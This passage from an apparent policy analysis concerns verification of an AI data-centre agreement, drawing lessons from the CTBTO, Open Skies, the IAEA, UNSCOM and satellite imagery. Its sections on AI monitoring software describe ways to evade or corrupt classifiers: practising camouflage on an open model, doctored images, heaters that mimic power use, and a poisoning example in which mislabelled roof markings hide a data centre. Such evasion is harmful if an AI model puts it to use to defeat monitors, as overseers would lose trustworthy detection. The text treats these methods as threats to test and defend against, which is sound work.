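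The organisation gives them a software package called "NDC in a box" and trains their staff. In 2025 it installed equipment in Djibouti, Eswatini, the Gambia, Solomon Islands and Yemen. An AI verification body would need a similar programme from the start. It would probably be more expensive, because seismologists are easier to find than people who can interpret records from an AI data centre.

Sharing on this scale costs money. The organisation's budget for 2025 was about $139 million, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), but host countries must pay to maintain more than a hundred auxiliary earthquake stations, and some poorer hosts cannot afford to. The auxiliary stations delivered 84% of the data they should have in 2024, compared with almost 98% for the stations that record low-frequency sound. The European Union, Germany, Italy and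 Kazakhstan have helped pay for repairs.

Host countries also own and operate the stations, so they can stop the data at its source. In August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range in northern Russia killed several people and released radiation. Within days, several Russian stations that detect radioactive particles stopped transmitting, and the Russian government said sharing their data was voluntary. Everyone still had equal access to the archive, but it was missing data from these stations for critical days after the explosion.

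### A test of shared data in 2026

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organisation, replied on 6 February that its stations had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, presents this statement alongside a more detailed one he gave on 17 February. In the second statement, he said the stations had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, at about the time the Americans gave, both more than 100 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur.

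An American official put the magnitude at about 2.75 (*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, Arms Control Today), which is very faint. CTBTO (2026) stated that the network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these events were far below that level. Floyd added that nobody could confidently tell the cause from these data alone.

Although the archive did not settle the dispute, it let other governments look up the recordings from a particular minute almost six years earlier and see that something had happened and that the evidence was weak. Without it, they would have had only an American accusation. Shared data protects an accused state as long as the shared sensors are good enough to test the accusation. When an event is too small for the network to identify, other governments again depend on states with better instruments of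 their own.

### The same photographs for everyone

Under the Open Skies Treaty, which came into force in 2002, the United States, Russia and most of Europe photographed one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. The treaty's negotiators tried to make the flights equal in several ways.

They limited the sensors. Cameras could show details no smaller than 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck, and the limit for radar was three metres. Members could use only sensor types that all the others could buy, and the host could examine the aircraft before the flight and put its own people on board.

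They also set quotas. Each member had to accept a certain number of flights a year and could make no more than it accepted. The United States had to accept up to 42, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Portugal had to accept only two. Any member could buy a copy of the photographs from any flight, so a country without a suitable aircraft could still see the results.

This considerably reduced the disadvantage of countries such as Romania and Finland, which had no spy satellites in 2002 and could now get their own recent photographs of Russian bases. It did much less to reduce the American lead, because the United States could compare the photographs with sharper ones from its satellites. Washington mainly gained pictures it could show allies without revealing a secret. The United States also flew more often, with nearly 200 flights over Russia by 2016, compared with about 70 Russian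 flights over the United States.

The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and left that November. It claimed that Russia was studying American infrastructure, and also complained that Russia restricted access to its own territory. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, to 500 kilometres. It refused flights close to its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, and in 2019 it rejected a planned route over a military exercise. European members shared many of these complaints but thought the treaty was still worth keeping.

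Russia's reasons for leaving had more to do with who received the photographs. It feared that America's allies would keep flying over Russia and pass their photographs to the United States, which Russia could no longer fly over. It asked the remaining members to promise in writing not to share the photographs with the United States and to allow flights over American bases in Europe. Their answers did not satisfy Russia, and it left in December 2021.

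Russia may also have wanted an excuse, but its worry was reasonable. If every member gets the data, a member that leaves may still get it through its allies, while the others can no longer observe its territory. An access rule therefore has to cover former members.

Commercial satellites now capture finer detail than the treaty's cameras. Korda (2026) reports in *Eyes in the Sky* that several companies sell images showing details of 25 centimetres or less. But these companies' customers have no treaty right to the images.

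### What the IAEA keeps to itself

The IAEA follows nearly the opposite rule. Its standard inspection agreement bars the agency from publishing what its inspectors learn or passing it to other states. The agency may give specific information to its board of 35 governments and to staff who need it for their work. It publishes a summary of its conclusions each year.

Limiting who receives inspection records protects security as well as companies. The design of a uranium enrichment plant is useful to anyone who wants to make a bomb, so sending the records to every member would help spread the weapons that inspections are meant to prevent. Records from an AI laboratory could likewise help spread dangerous models if they showed how to train one.

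Governments that are not on the board have to trust the agency's conclusions, because neither they nor outside experts can repeat its measurements. The inspected state is better placed, because it knows what it showed the inspectors and can dispute their interpretation.

The secrecy is also least reliable in the most sensitive cases. The agency sends its reports on Iran to member governments as restricted documents, but journalists often have them within hours. Iran has repeatedly accused the agency of letting sensitive information reach its enemies. Whether or not the accusations are true, a body that alone holds the secrets will be blamed for any leak, so it needs records of who looked at what, if only to defend itself.

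### France's satellite agency

In 1978 only the United States and the Soviet Union had satellites good enough to check most arms agreements. That year, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France proposed at the United Nations that an international agency help verify agreements and monitor crises from space on behalf of all countries.

A group of UN experts studied the idea and reported in 1981 that it was feasible. They suggested building the agency in three stages:

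1. The agency would interpret images that states gave it.
2. It would build ground stations to receive images directly from those states' satellites.
3. It would launch satellites of its own.

The experts estimated that the agency would cost well under 1% of what the world spent on arms each year.

Neither superpower supported the plan. Its first two stages depended on their images, which they had little to gain by sharing. They already verified their agreements with each other and did not want an agency run by third countries to judge the results. Gleason and Riesbeck, writing for an American non-profit that advises the government on space, explain that the superpowers never defined "national technical means" in their treaties because a definition might have revealed how they collected information and what their satellites could see. An international agency would have needed to know exactly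 what the images showed and how sharp they were.

The French proposal also came at a bad time. The United States had kept the existence of its spy satellites secret since 1962, and President Carter first acknowledged them publicly in 1978, the year of the proposal. Some Soviet officials still objected to American satellites passing overhead.

France and its allies later built parts of the plan for themselves. France launched a satellite in 1986 and sold its images. In 1991 the Western European Union, a defence alliance, set up a centre in Spain to interpret satellite images. The European Union took over the centre in 2002. The centre is roughly the first stage of the French plan, but only for allies. An agency with the same task today could buy most of its images, so the superpowers could no longer stop it just by refusing to supply images.

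### Cooperative technical means

A state can help the other side's satellites by deliberately showing them things they could not otherwise see, instead of merely promising not to interfere with them. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) calls this "cooperative technical means". It proposed the approach for the United States and Russia shortly before New START expired, because Russia would no longer admit inspectors.

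States could use their own satellites or buy commercial images. Both optical and radar images would be accepted, and radar works at night and through cloud. The two sides would also resume exchanging figures on their forces, so that each could check the other's figures against the images.

| What the owner exposes | What the images can show | What they cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The inside of a missile silo or submarine tube, at a time the other side picks | Whether it appears to hold a missile | A dummy, or a cover over an empty tube |
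| Codes on bombers and mobile launchers, painted to be readable from above | How many are at each base | Undeclared launchers elsewhere |
| The front of a missile with its cover off | How many warheads it could be carrying | That some of them are decoys |
| Access roads to a warhead store, covered with compacted sand or metal chains | Whether trucks have used the roads | The removal of a few warheads |

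The warhead count would be an upper limit, because a missile that displays four cones carries at most four warheads. Its owner has little reason to pretend that a decoy is real.

Morić and Korda admit that this would at first be less certain than inspection. They argue that large-scale cheating would still be hard to hide, partly because the cheater would have to evade satellite detection repeatedly. The American government's own record partly supports them. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, American officials were still highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale.

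### States without good satellites

Cooperative technical means favour states with good satellites. Morić and Korda reproduce a commercial satellite image, with a resolution of 30 centimetres, that shows five bumps in the open tubes of a submarine. The bumps could be missile canisters or seals that keep out water. Images from American spy satellites would probably show which, because they capture details as small as 10 centimetres. President Trump revealed this capability in 2019 when he posted one of the images on Twitter. A country that relied on commercial images might see an open missile tube without learning whether it was loaded.

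How often a state can look also matters. An American laboratory once estimated that crews need about 12 hours to load a large Russian missile into its silo. A state that gets one usable image a day, at an unpredictable time, has a 50% chance of seeing any one loading. If it gets an image only every four days, the chance is 12.5%. Suppose a cheat loads ten silos at separate times. The chance of seeing at least one of the loadings is then

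- 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9% with daily images
- 1 − 0.875¹⁰ ≈ 74% with an image every four days.

The state with fewer images would probably detect a large violation but miss a small one. Both figures depend on the cheater being unable to predict when the satellites will pass.

Other countries could also watch. When Russia opens a silo for an American satellite, a Chinese satellite overhead at the time gets the same view, while Brazil, which has no comparable satellite, sees nothing. Morić and Korda propose keeping the times secret and the viewing windows short. They also point out that a satellite image taken from hundreds of kilometres away reveals little about how a warhead works, and that governments have published much clearer photographs of their own warheads.

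They suggest that countries without suitable satellites use commercial imagery. Silverstein's standard is stricter. He thinks every party should be able to do its share of the checking without outside help, because verification usually takes place between states that distrust each other. If most members rely on the sensors of one or two, only those one or two are in effect verifying the agreement. He adds that commercial companies can widen access but may also gain undue influence over how states behave.

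Using the images takes skill as well as money. Korda, who helped discover hundreds of new Chinese missile silos in commercial images in 2021, says analysts can take years to learn where to look and what to look for. Most analysts outside government, including Korda, taught themselves.

### When the seller stops selling

In March 2025, the American government suspended Ukraine's accounts on a programme through which it buys satellite images from Maxar, now called Vantor, and shares them with partners. The suspension came without warning in the middle of a war, during a pause in American military aid, and ended a few days later after talks in Saudi Arabia. Maxar's other customers were not affected, and Ukraine could still get images from European companies.

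A government can also restrict images that customers buy directly. American satellite companies need a licence, which allows the government to limit what they collect and sell when national security requires it. Since the 1990s, American law has stopped them from selling images of Israel that are sharper than those foreign companies offer. A government can also outbid other customers. In October 2001 the United States bought exclusive rights to new images of Afghanistan from Ikonos, an American commercial satellite.

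A verification body could protect itself by buying from companies in several countries. If three suppliers each had a 10% chance of cutting it off in a crisis, and they decided independently, the chance of losing all three would be one in a thousand, but suppliers in allied countries would probably not decide independently. For an agreement between the United States and China, the body should have at least one American and one Chinese supplier, and ideally a third from a country allied with neither. Comparing their pictures of the same place would also make it harder for any of them to pass off a doctored one.

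### A model access rule

For an agreement on AI data centres, the parties could share satellite images as freely as the test ban organisation shares its recordings, and protect readings from inside the buildings as the IAEA protects its inspection records. The rule might read as follows, with numbers that the negotiators could adjust:

1. Every party receives the body's satellite images within 24 hours of their arrival.
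2. Only the body receives readings from inside a data centre. Within seven days, it tells every party whether the readings match what the owner declared and how it reached that answer.
3. Any party may ask for further data through officials it has nominated, whether or not it owns sensors or has paid its dues. Within 48 hours the body either provides the data or explains its refusal in writing.
4. An accused party receives all the evidence that the body holds against it within 48 hours. Experts from three uninvolved states may repeat the analysis on the body's premises, but may not take copies away.
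5. The body logs every request and every use of the data, including by its own staff. After 90 days, the owner of a data centre may read the entries about it.
6. The body keeps satellite images permanently. It deletes readings from inside data centres after two years, unless a dispute about them is open.
7. A party may appeal against a refusal or a planned release. Three judges from uninvolved states decide within ten days.
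8. No state may end another's access on its own. A suspension needs a two-thirds vote of the parties, and never covers evidence against the suspended party.
9. A state that leaves the agreement receives no new data, and the remaining parties may not pass any to it.

The 48 hours come from the test ban treaty, which gives a state that long to answer another state's request for an explanation. The seven days are a compromise. A shorter deadline would produce more mistakes, and a week's delay does little harm because a large training run lasts months.

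Governments need to see the log of requests to tell whether a rival is asking questions unrelated to the agreement. But they should see it only after a delay, because requests reveal suspicions. A government that learned at once that three others had asked about one of its sites would know which site's evidence to hide.

Deleting old readings stops a rival from reanalysing them years later, but it also makes it harder to reopen a case, as the United States did with the events of 2020. The body can reduce this problem by keeping a hash of each deleted reading while the owner keeps the original. If a dispute arises, the owner has to produce data that match the hash. An owner that claims to have lost the data cannot prove its innocence, but everyone can see that data are missing.

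Suppose the United States accuses China of using a declared data centre for a forbidden training run. Brazil already has the satellite images and the body's last answer about the site. China can see the readings the body relies on, and experts from, say, Brazil, India and Switzerland can check the calculation. The rule cannot make the United States reveal intelligence it has not given the body.

The ban on cutting off access needs physical safeguards as well as legal ones. If the only copy of the archive were in Virginia, the United States could block access to it despite the agreement. The body would therefore keep complete copies in at least two countries that are not allies, and the governments that license its satellite suppliers would promise not to restrict sales to it. A government could break that promise in a crisis, but suppliers licensed by other governments would still be taking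 pictures.

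## Checking the AI that interprets the data

Suppose the United States and China receive the same satellite images and power readings, and neither government withholds any data. American software flags a building in Inner Mongolia as an undeclared data centre, while Chinese software classes it as a warehouse. A country without such software has to choose which result to believe, and it can only choose sensibly if somebody has measured how often each program is wrong and which countries it is wrong about.

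### How an image becomes an alert

A typical system works in four steps:

1. The software cuts a satellite image into small squares. A vision model that has already learned from a large collection of ordinary pictures turns each square into a list of numbers describing its shapes and textures.
2. A smaller model, the classifier, turns those numbers into a score between 0 and 1. It has learned from examples that people labelled as data centres or as something else.
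3. If the score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8, the software issues an alert.
4. An analyst looks at the image and decides whether to drop the alert, order more images or report it.

Power readings can go through the same steps, with an hour of readings in place of a square. Pictures of an air base can too, and Morić and Korda suggest using AI to detect, classify and count bombers there.

*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this type for camera footage from nuclear plants. No ready-made models existed for the objects that interest inspectors, and plants vary widely, so the tool trains a separate classifier for each camera and each area of interest. Because labelling thousands of frames would take too long, the software selects the frames whose labels would most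 improve the classifier and copies each label to similar frames.

### Where bias enters

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so a classifier for power readings would probably be trained mainly on data from American buildings full of Nvidia chips. A Chinese data centre with Huawei chips and a different cooling system may draw power in patterns that are rare in the training data. The classifier might then score legitimate work there as suspicious, or miss a real violation.

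The labels used to train a classifier can reflect one side's assumptions. If American analysts label every example, they may mark a guarded compound near a Chinese army base as suspicious and a similar one in Virginia as commercial. The classifier will apply the same distinction to later images, and its scores will look more objective than the analysts' opinions did.

A lower alert threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms, and someone could set it lower for states they distrust. The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem in deciding how closely to watch each state. Its staff estimate how long a state would need to obtain bomb material by each possible route, and they put more effort into the faster routes. Thirteen countries, including the United States and Russia, and the European Commission helped with the method. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness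 and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency had applied the method to 45 states by mid-2025 and can "differentiate between States without discrimination". A verification body could set its alert thresholds by a similar written rule.

The company that supplies the software may also depend on one government for its income. It could favour that government on purpose, or just know its needs better. It usually controls the updates too, and an update can change every score even if the verification body keeps the same threshold.

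Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists identifies three sources of bias in AI monitoring of nuclear weapons: compromises in designing the workflow, flaws in the image analysis itself, and the biases analysts add when they interpret the results. Her typology is outlined in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Programme* (2026) for a conference in Uppsala. She argues that the debate on AI and national security badly underrates how these sources interact. Testers can use the typology to decide where to look for bias, but not to estimate how large each bias is.

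### What the error rates mean

Suppose a country has 1,000 sites, one of which breaks the agreement. The software has a 90% chance of flagging the violation and a 1% chance of flagging any compliant site. It will raise about

999 × 0.01 ≈ 10

false alarms, so only about one alert in twelve is real. If the false alarm rate is 5%, there are about 50 false alarms and only about one alert in 56 is real. The software is not especially bad in either case. Compliant sites simply outnumber the violation so heavily that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

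Suppose an AI system monitors 1,000 sites in country A and 1,000 in country B. Each country has one violation, and the system's false alarm rate is 1% in A and 5% in B. It would wrongly flag about 10 sites in A and 50 in B. If governments treat alerts as accusations, B faces five times as many false accusations as A, though nobody intended this. Publishing only the average rate of 3% would hide the difference.

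The verification body could raise the threshold for B until its false alarm rate also falls to 1%, but the software would then miss more violations there.

| | False alarms in A | False alarms in B | Detection in A | Detection in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | 10 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| Higher threshold for B | 10 | 10 | 90% | 73% |

The 73% figure depends on the assumption that the scores of compliant sites and of violations in B form two bell curves of equal width. At a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the average compliant site. With 90% detection, the same threshold is 1.28 below the average violation, so the two averages are 2.93 apart. A 1% false alarm rate requires a threshold 2.33 above the average compliant site. That is 0.60 below the average violation, so 73% of violations score above it.

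A would object to the second row because B's cheating is now harder to detect than A's. To treat both countries equally without detecting less cheating, the developers need more examples from B, and B may have to supply them. A government that keeps its ordinary data centres secret is likely to face more false alarms about them.

### Testing before anyone relies on it

The most direct safeguard is to publish the error rates for each country, but measuring them takes many test cases. If the software checks 300 compliant sites in a country without a false alarm, its false-alarm rate there is probably below 1%, because software with a 1% rate would do that well only 5% of the time. Few countries have 300 large data centres. The testers could combine similar countries or take several records from each site, although records from the same site tend to produce the same mistakes.

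Detection rates are harder to measure than false alarm rates because real violations are rare, so the parties would have to stage some. If the software found 18 of 20 staged violations, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Publishing exact detection rates would also help a cheat find where the software is weakest. The body could publish false alarm rates in full and detection rates only in broad bands.

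Both figures depend on the test set. Each party could contribute the same number of examples and challenge the labels on the others' before anyone runs a model. Part of the set should stay sealed, or developers will tune their models to the examples they know. Computer-generated images can help where real ones are secret. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States created a set called Limbo, which mixes real and generated images of containers for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* describes how Sandia tested the generated images and improved them over several rounds. A model may still do better on generated images than on real ones.

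The parties should also try to fool the software. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, warns that someone could manipulate satellite images. Test teams could submit doctored images, build dummy warehouses, or run heaters to imitate the power use of permitted work.

They could also attack the training data. Suppose one party supplies a few hundred pictures in which every building with a blue square on its roof is labelled "warehouse". The classifier may learn to ignore any building with a blue square, including a hidden data centre. The body therefore needs to know who supplied each example and be able to retrain the model without that party's contributions. The drawback of all these tests is that the testers learn which tricks work.

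### Does publishing the model help cheats?

An open model, which anyone can download and run, lets an accused state repeat the analysis behind an alert. It also lets a cheat practise. Suppose one camouflage design in ten would fool the software. If the model is secret, the cheat picks a design, has a 10% chance of success, and may learn of a failure only when inspectors arrive. If the model is public, the cheat can try twenty designs on its own computer, and the chance that at least one works is

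1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

This is a severe form of the problem with demonstrable control that *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* identifies, because showing the watched party how a tool works may also show it how to evade the tool.

Keeping the model secret protects less than the calculation suggests. An image designed to fool one model often fools others trained on similar data, so a cheat can practise on a substitute model. Fooling an image classifier is also not enough, because the same building has to look ordinary on radar and in electricity records for months.

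Escrow is a compromise between secrecy and publication. The verification body deposits a copy of the model, its alert threshold and a list of its training data with custodians in uninvolved states, and publishes a hash of the files. If a party disputes an alert, experts run the deposited copy on the original image and use the hash to check that nobody has changed the model since it was deposited. The custodians have to keep old versions working, and they might leak them. Some suppliers will refuse to hand over their code.

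The parties could also set different rules for searching and accusing. A government could search for suspicious buildings with any software, including secret models. To accuse another party formally, it would have to present evidence that others can confirm with the public model or check for themselves. A party that was cheating could prepare for the public model but not for the secret ones. This seems better than making everything public or everything secret, though it does little for states without their own search software.

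### Rival teams and human explanations

The verification body could ask an American team and a Chinese team to analyse the same images separately. Suppose each team's software detects 90% of violations and has a 5% false alarm rate, and that the two systems make mistakes independently.

- If the body acts only when both teams raise an alert, it gets two or three false alarms per 1,000 sites, but detects only 81% of violations.
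- If it acts when either team does, it detects 99% but gets about 97 false alarms.

The two teams would make some of the same mistakes if both started from the same public vision model, so each should at least label its own examples. Using two teams costs about twice as much as using one. A government might order its team never to flag sites in its own country, so the body should take more pictures when the teams disagree and not let either team veto an alert.

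A human analyst should also be able to justify every alert without mentioning the model. A score of 0.93 from the software gives the accused state no specific claim to rebut. If the analyst instead writes that the building has a large substation, rows of cooling units and no loading bays, the state can challenge each point, for example with a photograph of the loading bays.

Some correct alerts will fail this requirement because the pattern is too faint for a person to recognise. The body could still order more images in response to them. Analysts may also start finding reasons to agree with whatever the software flags. To discourage this, a supervisor can mix flagged sites with an equal number of unflagged ones and hide the software's scores, though this doubles the analysts' work.

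### AI at the IAEA and the test ban organisation

The IAEA has far more material than its staff can examine closely. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collects published information such as scientific papers. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges in the Collection* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) describes how the agency is developing machine learning to identify the relevant items in this published information and sort them by subject.

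In January 2025 the IAEA invited thirty outside experts to Vienna to discuss AI. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, says that AI already saves effort in sorting public information and reviewing camera footage, but "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". It suggests that the agency build its own realistic tests for satellite image software and consider smaller, more transparent models for jobs such as classifying text. Small models are also easier to put in escrow and to explain to an accused state.

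The clearest recent result comes from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, which has begun using the camera tool that Casado-Coscolla and colleagues describe. The EU's Joint Research Centre developed the tool. In one case it cut the number of events that inspectors had to review closely over six months from 700 to 11, a 98% reduction, according to the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The centre says the tool still spots everything that matters. The 98% measures only the work saved, and it is more important to know how many of the other 689 events an inspector would have wanted to see.

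Training a model for each camera removes one source of bias, because the examples come from the plant where the model will be used. But it also complicates comparisons between countries. If the IAEA used this method for all its cameras, it would have at least 1,400 models, each with its own error rates. Six IAEA staff members helped write the paper on the tool, so the agency is at least interested in the method and may have to decide how to test that many models.

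Using one general model for every plant would make plants easier to compare. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) tried models that handle both pictures and text, which let a reviewer search footage by typing a description. In a training exercise, the software processed images overnight, and participants liked the results they were shown on the last day. Their approval does not show whether the software works equally well in an old Russian-designed plant and a new French one.

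The test ban organisation's software has to learn to tell explosions from earthquakes using unbalanced examples, because North Korea conducted all six of this century's confirmed nuclear tests, between 2006 and 2017. Software trained only on those tests might recognise a test in North Korean rock better than one elsewhere. Developers can add older tests and mining explosions, but these differ from a modern test in size or depth.

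On the other hand, the organisation is well placed to find its software's mistakes. Because its analysts correct the automatic lists of events, each reviewed bulletin shows which events the software missed or falsely detected, and in which region. Member states can also run their own software on the same recordings. An AI verification body that did not share its readings from inside data centres would have to make special arrangements for such comparisons.

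### The dispute over Palantir

Iran's quarrel with the IAEA has drawn attention to the agency's software, especially Palantir's. Palantir is an American data-analysis company that started with CIA funding and has supplied the Israeli and Ukrainian armed forces. Some critics say Palantir's software helped cause a war.

The IAEA's own announcement (2018) describes a project called MOSAIC, a three-year, €41 million modernisation of its computer systems involving 150 in-house professionals and more than 20 applications. Much of the work was routine, such as scanning old files and processing states' declarations faster. The announcement does not mention Palantir.

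Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018), citing officials and IAEA documents, reports that Palantir spent years adapting its predictive-policing software for the agency, and that the result was at the analytical core of MOSAIC. The software mapped links between people, places and nuclear material. It also helped inspectors plan and justify unscheduled visits, of which there had been 60 in Iran since 2016. An IAEA spokesman replied that the agency mined data in a secure environment and within its existing legal powers. Russia and the Non-Aligned group, which includes India and Brazil, were already voicing concern about the agency's growing powers.

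The main allegation came after the IAEA's May 2025 report on Iran. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, and Israel attacked the next day. The Ron Paul Institute, an American group opposed to military intervention, published a commentary alleging that the case against Iran came from Palantir's software. Klarenberg (2025), in *The IAEA's MOSAIC weapon*, also linked the software to the war, and Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) accused Palantir of informing the agency's assessments and then profiting from the conflict. Mona Ali Khalil, a former IAEA legal officer, wrote more cautiously in PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) that the company had "apparently" played a role in the report, citing Bloomberg's reporting and the agency's contract with Palantir.

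That evidence supports a much weaker claim than the allegation. Bloomberg described the software the agency used in 2018, which does not establish what it used seven years later or whether any sentence in the 2025 report depended on that software. Some details also changed in later coverage. Byline Times calls MOSAIC Palantir's platform and a $50 million AI system, but MOSAIC was the agency's own project, and $50 million was roughly the cost of the whole modernisation. Byline Times also mentions 400 million data objects when describing the monitoring of Iran, but Bloomberg's figure covered the whole world.

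Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, rejected the allegation at the United Nations on 30 October 2025. According to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-written summary of the meeting, he said that AI helps filter and order information but inspectors draw the conclusions. In this account, he denied that software replaces inspections, which is different from denying that the agency has used Palantir's products.

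Iran's own accusations are broader. Its government rejected the May 2025 report in a joint statement, according to Fortune (2025). *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) notes that it later accused Grossi of partiality. In November 2026 Iran's UN envoy alleged that the American military had used AI from Palantir and Anthropic to choose some 2,000 targets in four days of fighting, according to NewsAgo's *Iran denounces U.S. use of AI in war* (2026). That charge concerns the war and, even if true, would not show that inspection data reached the American military, but it helps explain why a state might distrust an inspectorate that used the same supplier.

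Grossi's answer also leaves room for a less obvious bias. Inspectors can draw every conclusion themselves and still depend on software to rank what they read. If it ranks a country highly, they visit more often, find more small discrepancies and record them, and those records raise the country's ranking again. A country they rarely visit produces no such records. Andreas Persbo, then head of the verification group VERTIC, told Bloomberg that a false assumption in such a system can convince analysts "that shadows are real".

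A verification body can test for this by choosing some of its visits at random among sites with the same legal status. If inspectors find as many problems on random visits as on those the software recommends, the software's ranking adds little. The body can also run a supplier's software on its own computers, give the supplier no access to the data, and log which alerts led to which visits. If the IAEA has such a log, experts from uninvolved states could check, for each paragraph of the May 2025 report, which evidence the software flagged and whether inspectors confirmed it by other means.

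## Handling intelligence supplied by member states

A verification body rarely has spy satellites, listening posts or informants of its own, so it depends on tips from governments that do. It needs these tips most for finding undeclared sites, because inspectors can measure what a state shows them but cannot search a whole country. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the IAEA looks for secret nuclear facilities by combining voluntary tips from intelligence agencies with its own limited information, then investigating the suspect site.

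Tips from member states can lead inspectors to places they would not have found alone. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA in 1991, recalled in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that several of the agency's inspections in Iraq that year, based on information from one government, helped to uncover important parts of a secret nuclear weapons programme. One team photographed trucks carrying calutrons, large machines for enriching uranium, which visits to declared sites would have missed.

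A government that supplies tips also decides which ones to withhold. Suppose states A and B each have five hidden sites, and an ally of A tells the verification body about four of B's and none of A's. Inspectors then find four violations in B and none in A. Every finding is correct, but someone reading them would wrongly conclude that only B cheats. A tip may also rest on a forged document, or a government may supply one to get inspectors into a place it wants to spy on.

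### UNSCOM and its suppliers

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its longer-range missiles. It set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check everything except the nuclear programme, which it assigned to the IAEA. Inspectors could go anywhere, interview anyone and receive intelligence from governments.

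The Council expected the inspections to be short, because sanctions had cut off Iraq's oil income and so given it a strong reason to declare everything. Instead, Iraq hid its biological programme until 1995 and destroyed many weapons without inviting the inspectors, who then couldn't tell what was left. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), a British investigation of the 2003 war, that checking Iraq's statements had turned into hide and seek.

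UNSCOM relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments. The United States and France gave it aerial images. Teams of 50 to almost 100 inspectors travelled through an American base in Bahrain, where they were briefed on the way in and debriefed on the way out. The United States could therefore learn a great deal from UNSCOM without planting anything in Iraq.

### The radio scanners

UNSCOM came to believe that the Iraqi units hiding weapons were the same ones that guarded President Saddam Hussein. In 1995 one of its inspectors, the former US marine Scott Ritter, proposed listening to their radios. UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, approved the plan in 1996. Inspectors carried ordinary commercial scanners into Iraq and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding, according to a Washington Post article that Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary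 of UNSCOM and spying?*

UNSCOM was eavesdropping to find weapons, but it could not decode its recordings, so the member states that supplied its intelligence controlled what it learned from the recordings. In September 1996 Ekeus complained to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had carried out three collection missions and received none of the data (Gellman, 1999, *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role*).

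In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that sent the signals to its National Security Agency. The agency returned only excerpts of the transcripts, which Israel had returned in full. American officials let only two people at UNSCOM see the excerpts: Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy. The officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work. UNSCOM had no way to check this, and at one point its officials were so suspicious that the Americans let them visit the agency and look at the raw material.

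The inspections also helped the eavesdroppers. UNSCOM timed some visits so that American intelligence could watch and listen while Iraqis moved things out of the way. These visits could produce useful intelligence even if the inspectors found an empty building.

### The hidden antennas

A separate American operation used UNSCOM's camera system. UNSCOM monitored more than 300 Iraqi factories and research sites remotely. Inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas inside them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops.

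These messages had almost nothing to do with banned weapons. One UNSCOM inspector said the commission had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about the antennas but did not tell either of the two chairmen. American officials said they had wanted a source that did not depend on a multinational body. They had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections and accepted it because they thought discovery was unlikely.

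Fairly soon, an Iranian agent in Baghdad reported coded transmissions from the UN headquarters there and guessed that Americans were behind them. Britain intercepted his message and asked the National Security Agency for an explanation in May 1997, but did not get one.

### What Washington and UNSCOM answered

The Washington Post and the Boston Globe published the main allegations about the scanners on 6 January 1999. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials first denied having worked with UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government, and described any other intelligence as a by-product of the search for weapons. Within two days they confirmed the radio intercepts and admitted keeping material that UNSCOM did not need. They argued that UN resolutions called on governments to help with intelligence, and blamed Iraq for using the same units to hide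 weapons and protect its president.

Butler said UNSCOM had never spied for anybody or helped others to do so. Advisers to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had told the *Washington Post* that he had convincing evidence of misuse. His spokesman rejected this the same day, saying in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999) that Annan had no evidence that UNSCOM had assisted American intelligence.

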